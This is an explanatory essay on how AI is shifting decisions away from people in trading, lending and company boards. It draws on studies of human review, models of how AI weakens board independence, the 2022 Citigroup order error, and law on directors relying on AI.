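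Human stock pickers have responded by changing how they work. Shanghai Minority Asset Management spent five years moving from human stock-picking to AI agents, a change it called "a matter of life and death". The firm kept its staff's central idea, that profits come from the majority's errors of judgement, but the agents now do much of the work of applying it by searching for signs of those errors.

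This is good evidence that investors move money to funds that perform well, and can do so quickly, but weaker evidence that the machines were more skilful. The 20-point lead covers one year and isn't adjusted for risk or style. Quants spread their money over thousands of shares, so they may have held more small companies than their human rivals, and a good year for small companies would then have raised their returns regardless of skill. Part of the growth in assets also came from investment gains rather than new clients.

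The quants' lead may not last either. One of their most popular products follows a share index but adjusts the weight of each company to try to beat it. In the first four months of 2026, its average excess return was 4%, less than half what it had been a year earlier. Foucault and colleagues suggest that the quants' growth may eventually level off through the same mechanism as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, though that would not necessarily bring the human managers back.

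Clients and regulators had turned against the same funds two years earlier. After management failures and complaints that quants made the market more volatile, Chinese exchanges restricted some uses of high-frequency trading and supervised borrowing more closely. In early 2024, models at one large firm, Lingjun, placed a concentrated batch of sell orders. The exchanges penalized the firm, and it fell into crisis. Lingjun then set stricter risk limits on its portfolio managers' algorithms and began to monitor all its trading in real time. People had kept control of the limits, and tightening them did not stop the firm from returning more than 70% on average in 2025, the best result among the top quants.

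Human-run funds have lasted much longer in the US. Quant funds made up 6.1% of actively managed US share funds in 2000 and 18.6% in 2017, according to research cited by Foucault and colleagues, so people still ran more than four fifths after 17 years. These figures predate LLMs and don't show whether the human-run funds prospered. Human traders do seem to be prospering at banks, which planned to hire more of them after their best year for market revenue since 2009, according to Oman Observer's *Banks plan trader hiring spree with uplift in business* (2026). The article also reports optimism among macro traders, who bet on developments such as changes in interest rates and currencies.

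What a manager knows seems to matter more than whether the manager is human. When investors began using satellite images to count cars outside US shops, fund managers who relied on traditional knowledge of those retailers did worse in the shares covered by the images. Other investors could learn from the images much of what the managers already knew. But satellite images can't show how many customers a hydrogen-powered aircraft will have before it exists, so a manager who understands the technology may keep an advantage. That advantage may grow if quants make prices more accurate in other respects, because the manager then faces less uncertainty about everything else.

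### When the program can choose the strategy

The history of trading is a good guide to how automation affects decisions that machines make faster than people and whose results firms can measure within seconds. It is a much weaker guide to strategy, because it does not show why people kept that work. Firms may have wanted people to set goals and limits, or they may have had no program that could. If the second reason was the main one, better AI could take over much of the work that human traders and managers still do.

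Foucault and colleagues cite a survey in which Dutch trading firms said that 80% to 100% of their algorithms relied on machine learning. It is unclear whether the models only supplied forecasts to programs with fixed rules or learned their own strategies. The second approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and increasingly repeats those that earn the most reward. Some banks use reinforcement learning to execute large orders.

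People still choose what to reward and what information the system receives. But a more capable AI could also propose the reward, test it on past data and recommend how much capital to give the resulting strategy, which has no parallel in the closing of the trading floors.

Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, says in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* that AI agents are poor at generating ideas and most useful for carrying out those of experienced researchers. He also finds that AI-developed signals often improve results on past data far more than in live trading. Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management describes competition in data and infrastructure as "simply an arms race", and says Jupiter has collected live data for 20 years. Both men work for established firms that benefit if clients think newcomers cannot catch up. Still,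 if Alentorn is right, a firm can face pressure to keep investing in AI even when speed is unimportant.

Trading volumes and staff numbers cannot show whether strategy is moving to machines, because a firm could employ the same managers and trade the same amount while AI chose its strategies. Better evidence would be records of who proposed each new strategy, risk-limit change and capital transfer, who could refuse it, and whether anyone did. If AI's share of the proposals rose from 10% to 80% over five years while people almost stopped changing them, control would probably have moved, although people might also be making fewer changes because the proposals had improved. To distinguish between these explanations, a firm could mix deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and count how many its managers caught.

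EU firms that use algorithmic trading must already notify regulators and, on request, describe their algorithms, systems and controls. Regulators could start by asking a few large firms for these descriptions every year.

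## Whether a human reviewer still makes the decision

Some people expect human control to survive in name only. They think firms will keep a human reviewer because customers, courts and regulators want one, but that the reviewer will have little influence over the AI's decisions and will still take the blame for the bad ones.

### A name on the decision

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the reputation of the system, and often of the people who designed and ran it.

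One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. News coverage mostly blamed human error. They did make the accident worse, but the designers had hidden information the operators needed, and managers had ignored a recurring blockage for weeks.

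Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a similar criticism of government policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Such policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who checks it.

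Financial firms also have a commercial reason to keep a person involved. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave 130 customers of a large German savings bank the chance to invest in ten personal loans. Each customer chose, received advice and chose again. The researchers randomly assigned customers to be told that the advice came from an AI model, a banker working with AI, or a banker. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than from AI alone, after adjusting for differences in the advice. Those told only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those told that AI had helped.

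A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased emotional trust rather than the belief that the advice was better. The bankers had not measurably improved the advice's accuracy. A bank could therefore profit from a banker's name even if the banker's judgement added nothing. These customers gained by following the advice, but a banker's name would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too.

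### Too much trust and too little

Reviewers can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They can also fail through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

Experts often discount AI advice. In their review of earlier research, Yang and colleagues cite studies in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers did this, possibly making worse decisions as a result. People tend to forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, and professionals may see the machine as a threat to their authority. But the review also cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters trusted a very accurate AI too much and screened job applications less well. This is a serious problem for supervising excellent AI, because reviewers have less reason to stay alert as errors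 become rarer.

LLMs may add to the problem because they can make a wrong answer sound convincing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues later ran an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. Those who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, and their work was over 40% better, according to Ferreira and Li (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*. But on a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Newer models would probably solve that problem, but a reviewer would still have to recognise their wrong answers to others.

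### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the study is largely a test of human review.

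The paper compares experiments that used different scores by calculating Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Performance of people and AI together | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
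| The same comparison, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but where AI was already better than people, adding a person usually made the result worse than AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. In a similar experiment with an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

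This finding supports the crowding-out argument's claim that human checks eventually cost more than they save. It also undermines a popular remedy, because telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its answer made no significant difference on average.

However, comparing the combination with the better of the two is a strict test, because a firm would have to know beforehand whether people or AI would do better, and picking the winner afterwards slightly overstates its performance. Many of the participants were students or people hired online for small tasks, who may have had little knowledge that the AI lacked. Results also varied greatly between experiments. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but with so few results this could easily be chance.

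### How many wrongful overrides a firm can afford

A reviewer can introduce more mistakes than they correct, like the board that corrected 4 of an AI's mistakes and made 6 new ones. In a hypothetical example, an AI system makes 1,000 lending decisions and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer corrects 20 of them. If the reviewer also overturns more than 20 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 2.1%, the bank ends up with more mistakes than if nobody had checked.

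The limit becomes much tighter as the AI improves. If the AI makes only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer still catches 40% of those errors, the review does net harm once the reviewer overturns more than 4 of the 990 correct decisions, or about 0.4%. A reviewer who used to improve the results could therefore start to make them worse, even with no decline in skill.

But mistakes rarely cost the same. If the bank approves a loan that goes bad, it might lose £5,000, while refusing a good customer might cost it £500 in lost profit. A missed error then costs ten times as much as a wrongful override, so the bank can tolerate ten times as many overrides.

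| AI errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors caught | Limit if all mistakes cost the same | Limit if a missed error costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) | 200 of 950 (21%) |
| 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) | 40 of 990 (4.0%) |

Assume that the AI's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, and a missed error costs k times as much as a wrongful override. Review then reduces losses only if the share of correct AI decisions that the reviewer overrides is below k × c × e/(1 − e).

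The reviewer's pay lowers the limit further. If the reviewer catches 20 errors and wrongly refuses 30 good customers, the bank saves £100,000 and loses £15,000, a gain of £85 per decision reviewed. With the better AI, the reviewer catches only 4 errors, which saves the bank £20,000. If the reviewer still wrongly refuses 30 good customers, the gain falls to £5 per decision. A review costing £20 would therefore be worth paying for only in the first case.

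The ten-to-one ratio also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. A reviewer who can approve loans that the AI has refused may cost the bank £5,000 with each mistake, so a bank might let its reviewers refuse loans the AI has approved but not overturn its refusals.

At the German savings bank, human reviewers often overruled the AI without improving the result. Yang and colleagues had 27 bankers assess loans, with and without the AI's risk ratings, and gave them the final say. After seeing the ratings, the bankers departed from the AI's recommendation about 30% of the time. Their accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that in every 100 recommendations, the bankers corrected roughly 13 or 14 errors and introduced 16 or 17. The bankers were clearly making their own decisions, but customers would have received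 equally good advice without them.

### Lenders who could overrule a model

Reviewers do better when they have information the model lacks. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a trial with Credit2B, which scores the customers of businesses that sell on credit. Its neural network recommends how much credit each customer should get. The trial covered 428 lenders and almost 500,000 borrowers. Many of the lenders could depart from the recommendation only within limits set by their employers.

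In late 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended credit limit. Departures from the model increased by 18% more among these lenders than among the others. The lenders with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall, and late payments in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the other lenders' portfolios over the next two months.

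The gain was concentrated among private companies that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For customers with more public information, the extra discretion made no measurable difference. Some of the lenders' notes record information that accounts would not reveal. In one case, a borrower had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the beginning.

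Where several lenders competed for a customer, giving them discretion made late payment worse. Total orders rose much more among lenders with the slider, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. That choice would be an error under a model trained only to predict late payment, but the company might not consider it one. The lenders' increases in credit were also much larger on average than their cuts, so a rule allowing them only to refuse credit would have prevented much of what they did.

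The trial lasted only two months. The control group also had some discretion, so the result shows the benefit of more human judgement over less, rather than over none. The researchers didn't register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that people can improve on a good financial model.

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans, found the opposite. Algorithmic decisions earned 10.2% more profit than human ones and led to 6.8% fewer defaults. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky, complex ones. The gap was also wider where the loan officers' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. The weaker human performance on complex loans is a problem for firms that plan to automate the easy cases and send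 the difficult ones to a person. A loan officer does not necessarily know something the model has missed just because a loan is complex.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender in China where people made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since made them with AI recommendations. The paper found that the officers added more profit when a decision used more soft information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that are hard to put into a database. They added less when they had conflicts of interest. The lender's history also shows that a firm can take authority back from AI, at least after two and a half years, when experienced loan officers are still easy to find.

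### Skills that fade without practice

The clearest measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

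The doctors' patients or workload might have changed at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole fall. But if the loan reviewer in the example became worse at catching errors by the same proportion, they would catch 16 of the 50 errors instead of 20, and the limit on wrongful overrides would fall from 2.1% to 1.7%. The larger danger is that the firm would not notice the decline until it had to work without the AI. A fund would find the decline particularly hard to measure, because nobody can count the good investments a manager failed to think of.

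### Who should have the last word

Economists have studied whether the person or the machine should decide last. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) models a decision that passes through several layers, each of which can correct errors but may introduce new ones. In the model, the layer with the greatest ability to correct errors relative to the new errors it makes should go last.

In an invented example, a bank starts with 1,000 draft decisions, 100 of them wrong. An AI system corrects 60% of the errors it is given and spoils 2% of the correct decisions. A person corrects 70% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct decisions. The ratio of the correction rate to the spoiling rate is 30 for the AI system and 14 for the person.

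| Order of review | Errors left in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 58 |
| AI, then the person | about 64 |
| The person, then AI | about 48 |

The person catches more errors than the AI does, but makes the result worse by going last, because by then few errors remain and there are many correct decisions that the person could wrongly change. When the person goes first, the AI removes many of the mistakes the person introduces. So the usual arrangement, in which AI proposes and a person approves, may waste the person's ability to catch errors.

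According to Ferreira and Li, Zhong's model implies that AI is typically best as the final decision-maker. The simple version of the model assumes that each layer works equally well whatever came before it, which is doubtful because a person who has seen the AI's answer may no longer think independently. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an error. If a fund's trustees want less risk than the AI's developers assumed, giving the AI the last word would undo the trustees' choice unless they set the risk limit as a rule that the AI could not change.

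Firms may also hesitate to give AI the decision because people would then put in less effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI agent to a model by Aghion and Tirole, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. A person who expects to be overruled has little reason to investigate. They find that a firm that needs the person's effort is more likely to give that person the decision, even if the AI's choices would match the firm's interests more closely. The firm may also prefer a less reliable AI, because a person who can depend on the machine works less hard.

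This makes the name-only arrangement look unstable. A person with formal authority and no information contributes nothing to the decision, so the firm gains only the use of the person's name. That may be enough if customers value the name as much as the German bank's customers did.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at the US bank Citigroup's London business accidentally created an order more than 7,000 times too large. The software followed fixed rules rather than using AI to make decisions, but the trader had the job that many firms would give a person who supervises an AI agent, which was to read the warnings and confirm the order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described the sequence in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024):

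1. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for quantity instead of value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.
2. The trader checked one field that normally showed the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.
3. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. Without scrolling down, the trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden.
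4. Blocks that the trader could not override removed $248 billion of orders. A final box gave the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".
5. Further controls stopped or suspended most of the remaining orders. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after the warnings appeared.

An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. At two seconds each, reading all 711 warnings would have taken about 24 minutes. The design made dismissing the warnings far easier than reading them, including the box that showed the true total.

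The people who were supposed to monitor trading did no better. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. Another team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake by looking at a separate risk system, not by responding to a warning. The system showed a rapidly growing bet on falling prices, when the trader expected a bet on rising ones.

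A limit on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, but the London desk had none. People choose such a limit, so it is also a form of human control, and it works when nobody is paying attention.

The case does not fit Elish's account of blame very well. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of UK banks, names the trader's mistake as the immediate cause but concentrates on Citigroup's controls, which the PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about. The two regulators fined the firm almost £62 million in total. Regulators can hold a firm responsible rather than the last person to click, although an employer might still blame that person.

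### When a review adds something

A firm should ask for a person's judgement when they are likely to have information the AI lacks, such as a conversation with a borrower or a client's plans to retire early. The amount of money at stake is a poor guide by itself, because a reviewer may have nothing to add about a large order in a heavily traded share but a lot to add about a small loan to an unusual company.

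The firm can protect that information by asking for the reviewer's own estimate before showing the AI's. Yang and colleagues did this with the German bankers, then showed them the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so that they would have to think. Instructions can help too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations. But a reviewer who looked for reasons to disagree with a very accurate system could easily exceed the limit on wrongful overrides.

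Firms therefore need to measure how often their reviewers catch errors. If the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer sees 20 decisions a day, the reviewer will see a real error about once a week. That is too rare to keep most people alert, or for the firm to find out quickly whether they are. Planting errors, as in the test suggested for trading strategies, would help with both problems. If a reviewer caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the firm could estimate the catch rate at 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

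Counting wrongful overrides is harder. A fund can follow the price of a share that its manager refused to buy, but a bank cannot see whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of the loans its reviewers want to refuse and accept the losses.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. A bank could apply the same test internally by not counting human review as a safeguard until it had measured how many errors reviewers catch and how many they introduce. A large firm could gather that evidence for trades and loans within a year or two, but a board that votes on one large acquisition every few years would have too few decisions to measure.

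## Boards of directors: AI advice, AI members and the law

A company board's two main jobs are to advise the chief executive on large decisions, such as whether a carmaker should buy a battery producer, and to monitor the chief executive, whom it can dismiss. These jobs can conflict because a chief executive who asks for advice has to admit to a problem, which the directors may take as a reason to find someone better.

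Ferreira and Li show how AI could weaken boards through this conflict without taking over any of their decisions. Their paper presents a mathematical model rather than a study of real companies, and they describe it as the first formal analysis of AI's effect on boards.

### Why owners might choose a weaker board

In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to work out whether it is worth doing. Deals vary in difficulty and chief executives in knowledge, and both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chief executive gets the answer right if their knowledge at least matches the difficulty, which happens half the time. Nobody can observe either number, but the chief executive can check the answer and find out that it is wrong. The argument then runs as follows:

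1. A chief executive with a wrong answer can ask the board. The directors can solve any problem, but helping distracts them from other duties, and this sometimes costs the company as much as the deal would have earned.
2. Asking reveals weakness. Chief executives who get the answer wrong have an average knowledge of one third, while a new one would have an average of one half. A board that cared only about the owners' profits would therefore replace anyone who asked.
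3. Chief executives know this, and may hide their problems. To keep them talking, the owners choose a friendlier board, meaning one that will sometimes keep a chief executive when a better replacement is available.
4. AI offers help in private. A chief executive who asks an AI system instead of the board keeps the job even if the AI is wrong.
5. The owners now have to make the board friendlier still, or the chief executive will stop asking it.

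Let s be the chance that the board's help succeeds, k the chance that AI solves a problem the chief executive could not, and p the chance that the board dismisses a chief executive who asks. Let w be the bonus for a successful deal and B the value that the chief executive puts on keeping the job. The chief executive asks the board only if

s × w + (1 − p) × B ≥ k × w + B.

The left side is what they expect from asking the board, and the right side is what they expect from asking the AI. Rearranging gives p ≤ (s − k) × w/B, so better AI directly reduces the risk of dismissal that a chief executive will accept. It also has an indirect effect, because a safer job is more attractive and the owners can therefore pay a smaller bonus. The smaller bonus makes the board's help less valuable to the chief executive, so the owners have to reduce the risk of dismissal again.

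In the example that Ferreira and Li use for their graphs, the board's help succeeds 60% of the time, and AI solves 20% of the problems that defeat the chief executive. Their formulas then imply that the chance of dismissal after asking for help falls from 50% to 28%. The chief executive is no better off, because lower pay cancels out the greater security. The owners' profit falls, though only by about 0.1%, because they keep more weak chief executives. These figures are illustrative, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

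AI can also improve a chief executive's own analysis instead of replacing the board's. In the model, this raises profits but still leads to a friendlier board. A more productive chief executive needs a smaller bonus to make an effort, and with a smaller bonus has less to gain from asking for help.

### How often the chief executive needs the board

A chief executive who uses AI only as an independent problem solver needs the board when a deal is too hard for both the executive and the AI. Suppose the AI can solve every problem up to difficulty a, and the chance that the chief executive knows too little for a deal of difficulty x is x. Adding up these chances for all deals above a gives the chance of needing the board, (1 − a²)/2. Without AI it would be one half, so the AI solves a share a² of the deals that defeat the chief executive. That share is k, so the chance of needing the board is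 (1 − k)/2.

| Hardest problem the AI can solve (a) | Share of the chief executive's failures it solves (k) | Chance that the chief executive needs the board |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 9.5% |

In the main version of the model, however, the chief executive asks the board more often than this. There is no time to check the AI's answer, so the chief executive must choose between the AI and the board. To make the board the better choice, the owners make it friendlier, and therefore weaker, than they would if the AI were not available. The chief executive then asks the board whenever their own answer fails, which is half the time, and never uses the AI to solve the problem.

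This works only while the board gives better help than the AI, because the chief executive stops asking the board once k exceeds s. A board whose help succeeded 60% of the time would lose its advisory role well before k reached 0.81.

Ferreira and Li also consider the case where AI's answers are quick to check. The chief executive can then try the AI first and go to the board only if it fails, so (1 − k)/2 becomes the actual chance of asking the board. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with k at 20%.

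| | Chance of asking the board | Chance of dismissal after asking | Chance that a chief executive whose own answer failed keeps the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| AI whose answers take too long to check | 50% | 28% | 72% |
| AI whose answers are quick to check | 40% | 42% | 67% |

Quick checking lets the owners have a tougher board, because the AI no longer competes with it. But weak chief executives still keep their jobs more often than they would without AI, because the board can't tell those the AI rescued from those who needed no help.

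### What the result depends on

The model has to assume a limit on severance pay. Without one, the owners could pay dismissed chief executives enough that they wouldn't mind losing the job, and then choose a fully independent board. Ferreira and Li point out that US tax law heavily penalises large severance payments, which in practice limits them to about three times base salary.

Giving the directors AI only partly offsets the effect of the chief executive's AI. Suppose it raises the success rate of the board's help from 60% to 80%, the same 20-point gain that the chief executive's AI offers. The chief executive would then accept a 42% chance of dismissal, still below the original 50%. The board's help would have to succeed 92% of the time to restore the 50%. A board that is better at fixing a weak chief executive's mistakes also has less to gain from finding a stronger one.

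Directors might instead use AI to discover problems that the chief executive has hidden. In the model, this doesn't discourage hiding, because a board that discovers a problem helps to solve it, so a chief executive who is caught does no worse than one who asked for help. A contract that penalised hiding problems would give the chief executive a reason not to, but Ferreira and Li think that strategic decisions are too complex to specify in such a contract. A log of the chief executive's AI use might provide some of the evidence needed to enforce a penalty, though it would also tempt them to use a private account.

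The least realistic assumption is that asking for help counts only as a sign of weakness. Many directors would worry more about a chief executive who never asked them anything, and they also hear from auditors, other executives and investors. Nobody has yet tested whether AI makes boards less independent. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know". They gave more answers, were right less often and felt more confident. A chief executive who reacted this way could stop consulting the board even without fearing dismissal, because they would not notice that they needed help.

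Other researchers expect AI to strengthen boards. Directors depend on what executives tell them, and INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Will Make Boards More Effective* notes that this information can be selective and often arrives just before a meeting. Larcker and colleagues at Stanford argue in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* that AI could narrow the gap between what directors and executives know by giving directors more and better information. *AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that AI could finally let boards provide the informed, independent oversight the law expects of them.

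But an AI system that reads only the company's own documents will miss whatever the executives left out. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a board that approved a safety plan based on surveys that covered the company's employees but not its contractors. Accidents fell among employees and rose at the contractors' sites, which had not received the same attention. An AI system could have summarised those surveys accurately and still overlooked the contractors. To make the board less dependent on the chief executive, the system would need information from elsewhere, such as customer complaints, court records or competitors' prices.

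### An AI board against six human ones

In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI chatbots. All seven had the same agenda and discussed the same business case. The chatbots interacted without human help, followed normal board procedure and shared a structured memory.

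According to *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), researchers recorded a transcript of a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, how easily the company could implement the decision, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance.

The AI board did better in almost every category. Assessors wrote that the human directors went over the options repeatedly without choosing a clear strategy, rarely set concrete targets and made little use of the documents they had received. The AI board quoted figures from the documents, resolved discrepancies between them and specified next steps for its decisions. It did worse on the informal and personal aspects of governance, such as building trust.

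The experiment is good evidence that current AI can conduct an orderly, well-informed discussion, which many boards evidently find hard, but much weaker evidence that AI would make better decisions. The headings mostly cover the quality of the discussion, and nobody could find out whether any of the decisions would have made money. An AI board might recommend buying the battery producer, with clear targets and a detailed plan, and still be wrong, while a human board that hesitated might have noticed that the case for buying was weak.

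There was also only one AI board. If all seven boards had been equally good, each would have had a one in seven chance of coming first under any heading. Coming first under several headings adds less evidence than it seems to, because an assessor who likes a discussion will probably rate it highly under more than one. The AI assessors may also have favoured writing that resembled their own.

A written case also suits AI because all the important facts are in the documents, whereas real directors may learn more from a finance director's reluctance to answer a question. Real directors, unlike the simulated boards, also have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. If the carmaker's directors vote for the purchase, they may have to defend it to angry shareholders, persuade two sets of managers to work together and decide years later whether to sell.

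*Human vs AI CEOs*, an earlier simulation from Cambridge Judge Business School with similar limits, compared AI with human chief executives in a business game with 344 participants in 2024. The researchers concluded that AI performed impressively and could improve strategic planning, but could not take on the full responsibility of a chief executive.

Shekshnia and Yakubovich do not recommend replacing directors either. They suggest using AI boards to rehearse a discussion, test the options and look for blind spots. Shekshnia told Stern that AI could also summarise meeting papers, or warn the chair that one director had talked too long and another had not spoken. Yakubovich doubts people will ever be sure that AI will avoid major mistakes, and expects much of their future work to be catching those mistakes.

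In a poll of 500 chief executives, cited in the study's summary, 94% said AI could offer better advice than at least one member of their board. This is a weak claim, since a chief executive with nine excellent directors and one poor one could agree with it.

### Whether an AI system can be a director

In most large companies, the law would bar an AI system from the board, however good its advice. Delaware, the legal home of most of the largest US companies, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. German stock corporations must have two boards, and the same rule applies to both. The management board runs the company, and the supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers.

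UK law is slightly looser. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so another company can be a director too. In 2015, Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors, with room for exceptions, but governments did not bring it into force for at least a decade. An AI system could not be a director, because it is not a legal person. But a company with a board seat might vote as its AI system recommended, and the law would treat the company as the director and hold it responsible.

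### How far directors may rely on AI

Human directors can use AI much as they use other sources of advice, but they cannot hand over their responsibility. UK law requires them to exercise independent judgement and to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. A board that discussed an AI recommendation before accepting it would probably satisfy both duties. A board that had agreed in advance to accept every recommendation would struggle to show that it had used any judgement.

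After Nick Leeson's unauthorised trades ruined Barings bank in 1995, the English courts held that directors may delegate tasks to people they reasonably trust, but must still understand the business well enough to supervise them. The directors of a fund that let AI choose its investments would presumably have to know what the system was allowed to do, how it could fail and who was watching it.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. The statute describes these experts as persons, so a director who relied directly on a chatbot could not count on the same protection. A report from the finance director would be safer, even one written with AI. This gives boards a legal reason to get AI analysis through a person, whether or not that person improves it.

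In 2011, Germany's highest civil court set out a stricter test for relying on legal advice. Directors must choose an independent and qualified adviser, give the adviser all the relevant facts and check that the answer is plausible. If courts applied the same test to AI, directors would struggle most with the plausibility check. They could check an AI system's figures and ask it to explain its reasoning, but a convincing explanation would not prove that the system had actually reached its answer that way.

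A harder question is whether directors could breach their duties by ignoring AI advice that was better than their own judgement. Courts are generally reluctant to punish directors for honest decisions that turn out badly, and instead examine how the directors made them. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a Delaware case from 1985, directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing the agreement or any proper study of the company's value. The court found them grossly negligent, even though the sale price was well above the market value of the shares.

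A board that read an AI analysis, discussed it and gave reasons for disagreeing would therefore be fairly safe, but one that refused to look at an analysis might not be, especially once most boards used them. German law protects directors' business decisions only if the directors reasonably believed they had adequate information, and UK courts ask what a reasonably diligent director would have done. As AI becomes normal, both standards could come to include consulting it. In Delaware, directors would still face little risk of paying damages, because most large companies there exempt them from damages for carelessness. The exemption does not cover bad faith, so directors who deliberately ignored an AI system's warning about fraud could still be liable.

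Courts and the assessors in the INSEAD and Wharton experiment look at many of the same things, such as whether directors read the documents, considered the facts and discussed the alternatives. AI could therefore make a board much easier to defend in court without making its decisions much better.

Records of AI advice may also make directors less willing to disagree with it. Megan Pantelides of the consultancy Board Intelligence told Stern that boards worry about AI tools recording every remark, because investors who sue could obtain the recordings. If the AI had advised against buying the battery producer and the purchase failed, the investors' lawyers could ask for that advice first. Directors who had followed bad advice, by contrast, would have the same excuse as the officials in *The Chancellor Trap*. In *Can AI replace the boardroom?*, Armstrong argues that boards could become irrelevant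 by following the script.

### AI systems with a seat on the board

Several organisations have announced AI board members, but it is hard to tell from the title who makes the decisions. The earliest well-known case is Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm that said in 2014 it had put an algorithm on its board. The algorithm formally had a vote, according to INSEAD Knowledge, but in practice it supplied analysis for the human directors to consider. Many investment committees use software in the same way without giving it a title.

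In 2024, International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer. Observers can attend meetings and contribute, but they cannot vote. This avoids the legal problem, but the system could still be influential if the directors usually followed its suggestions.

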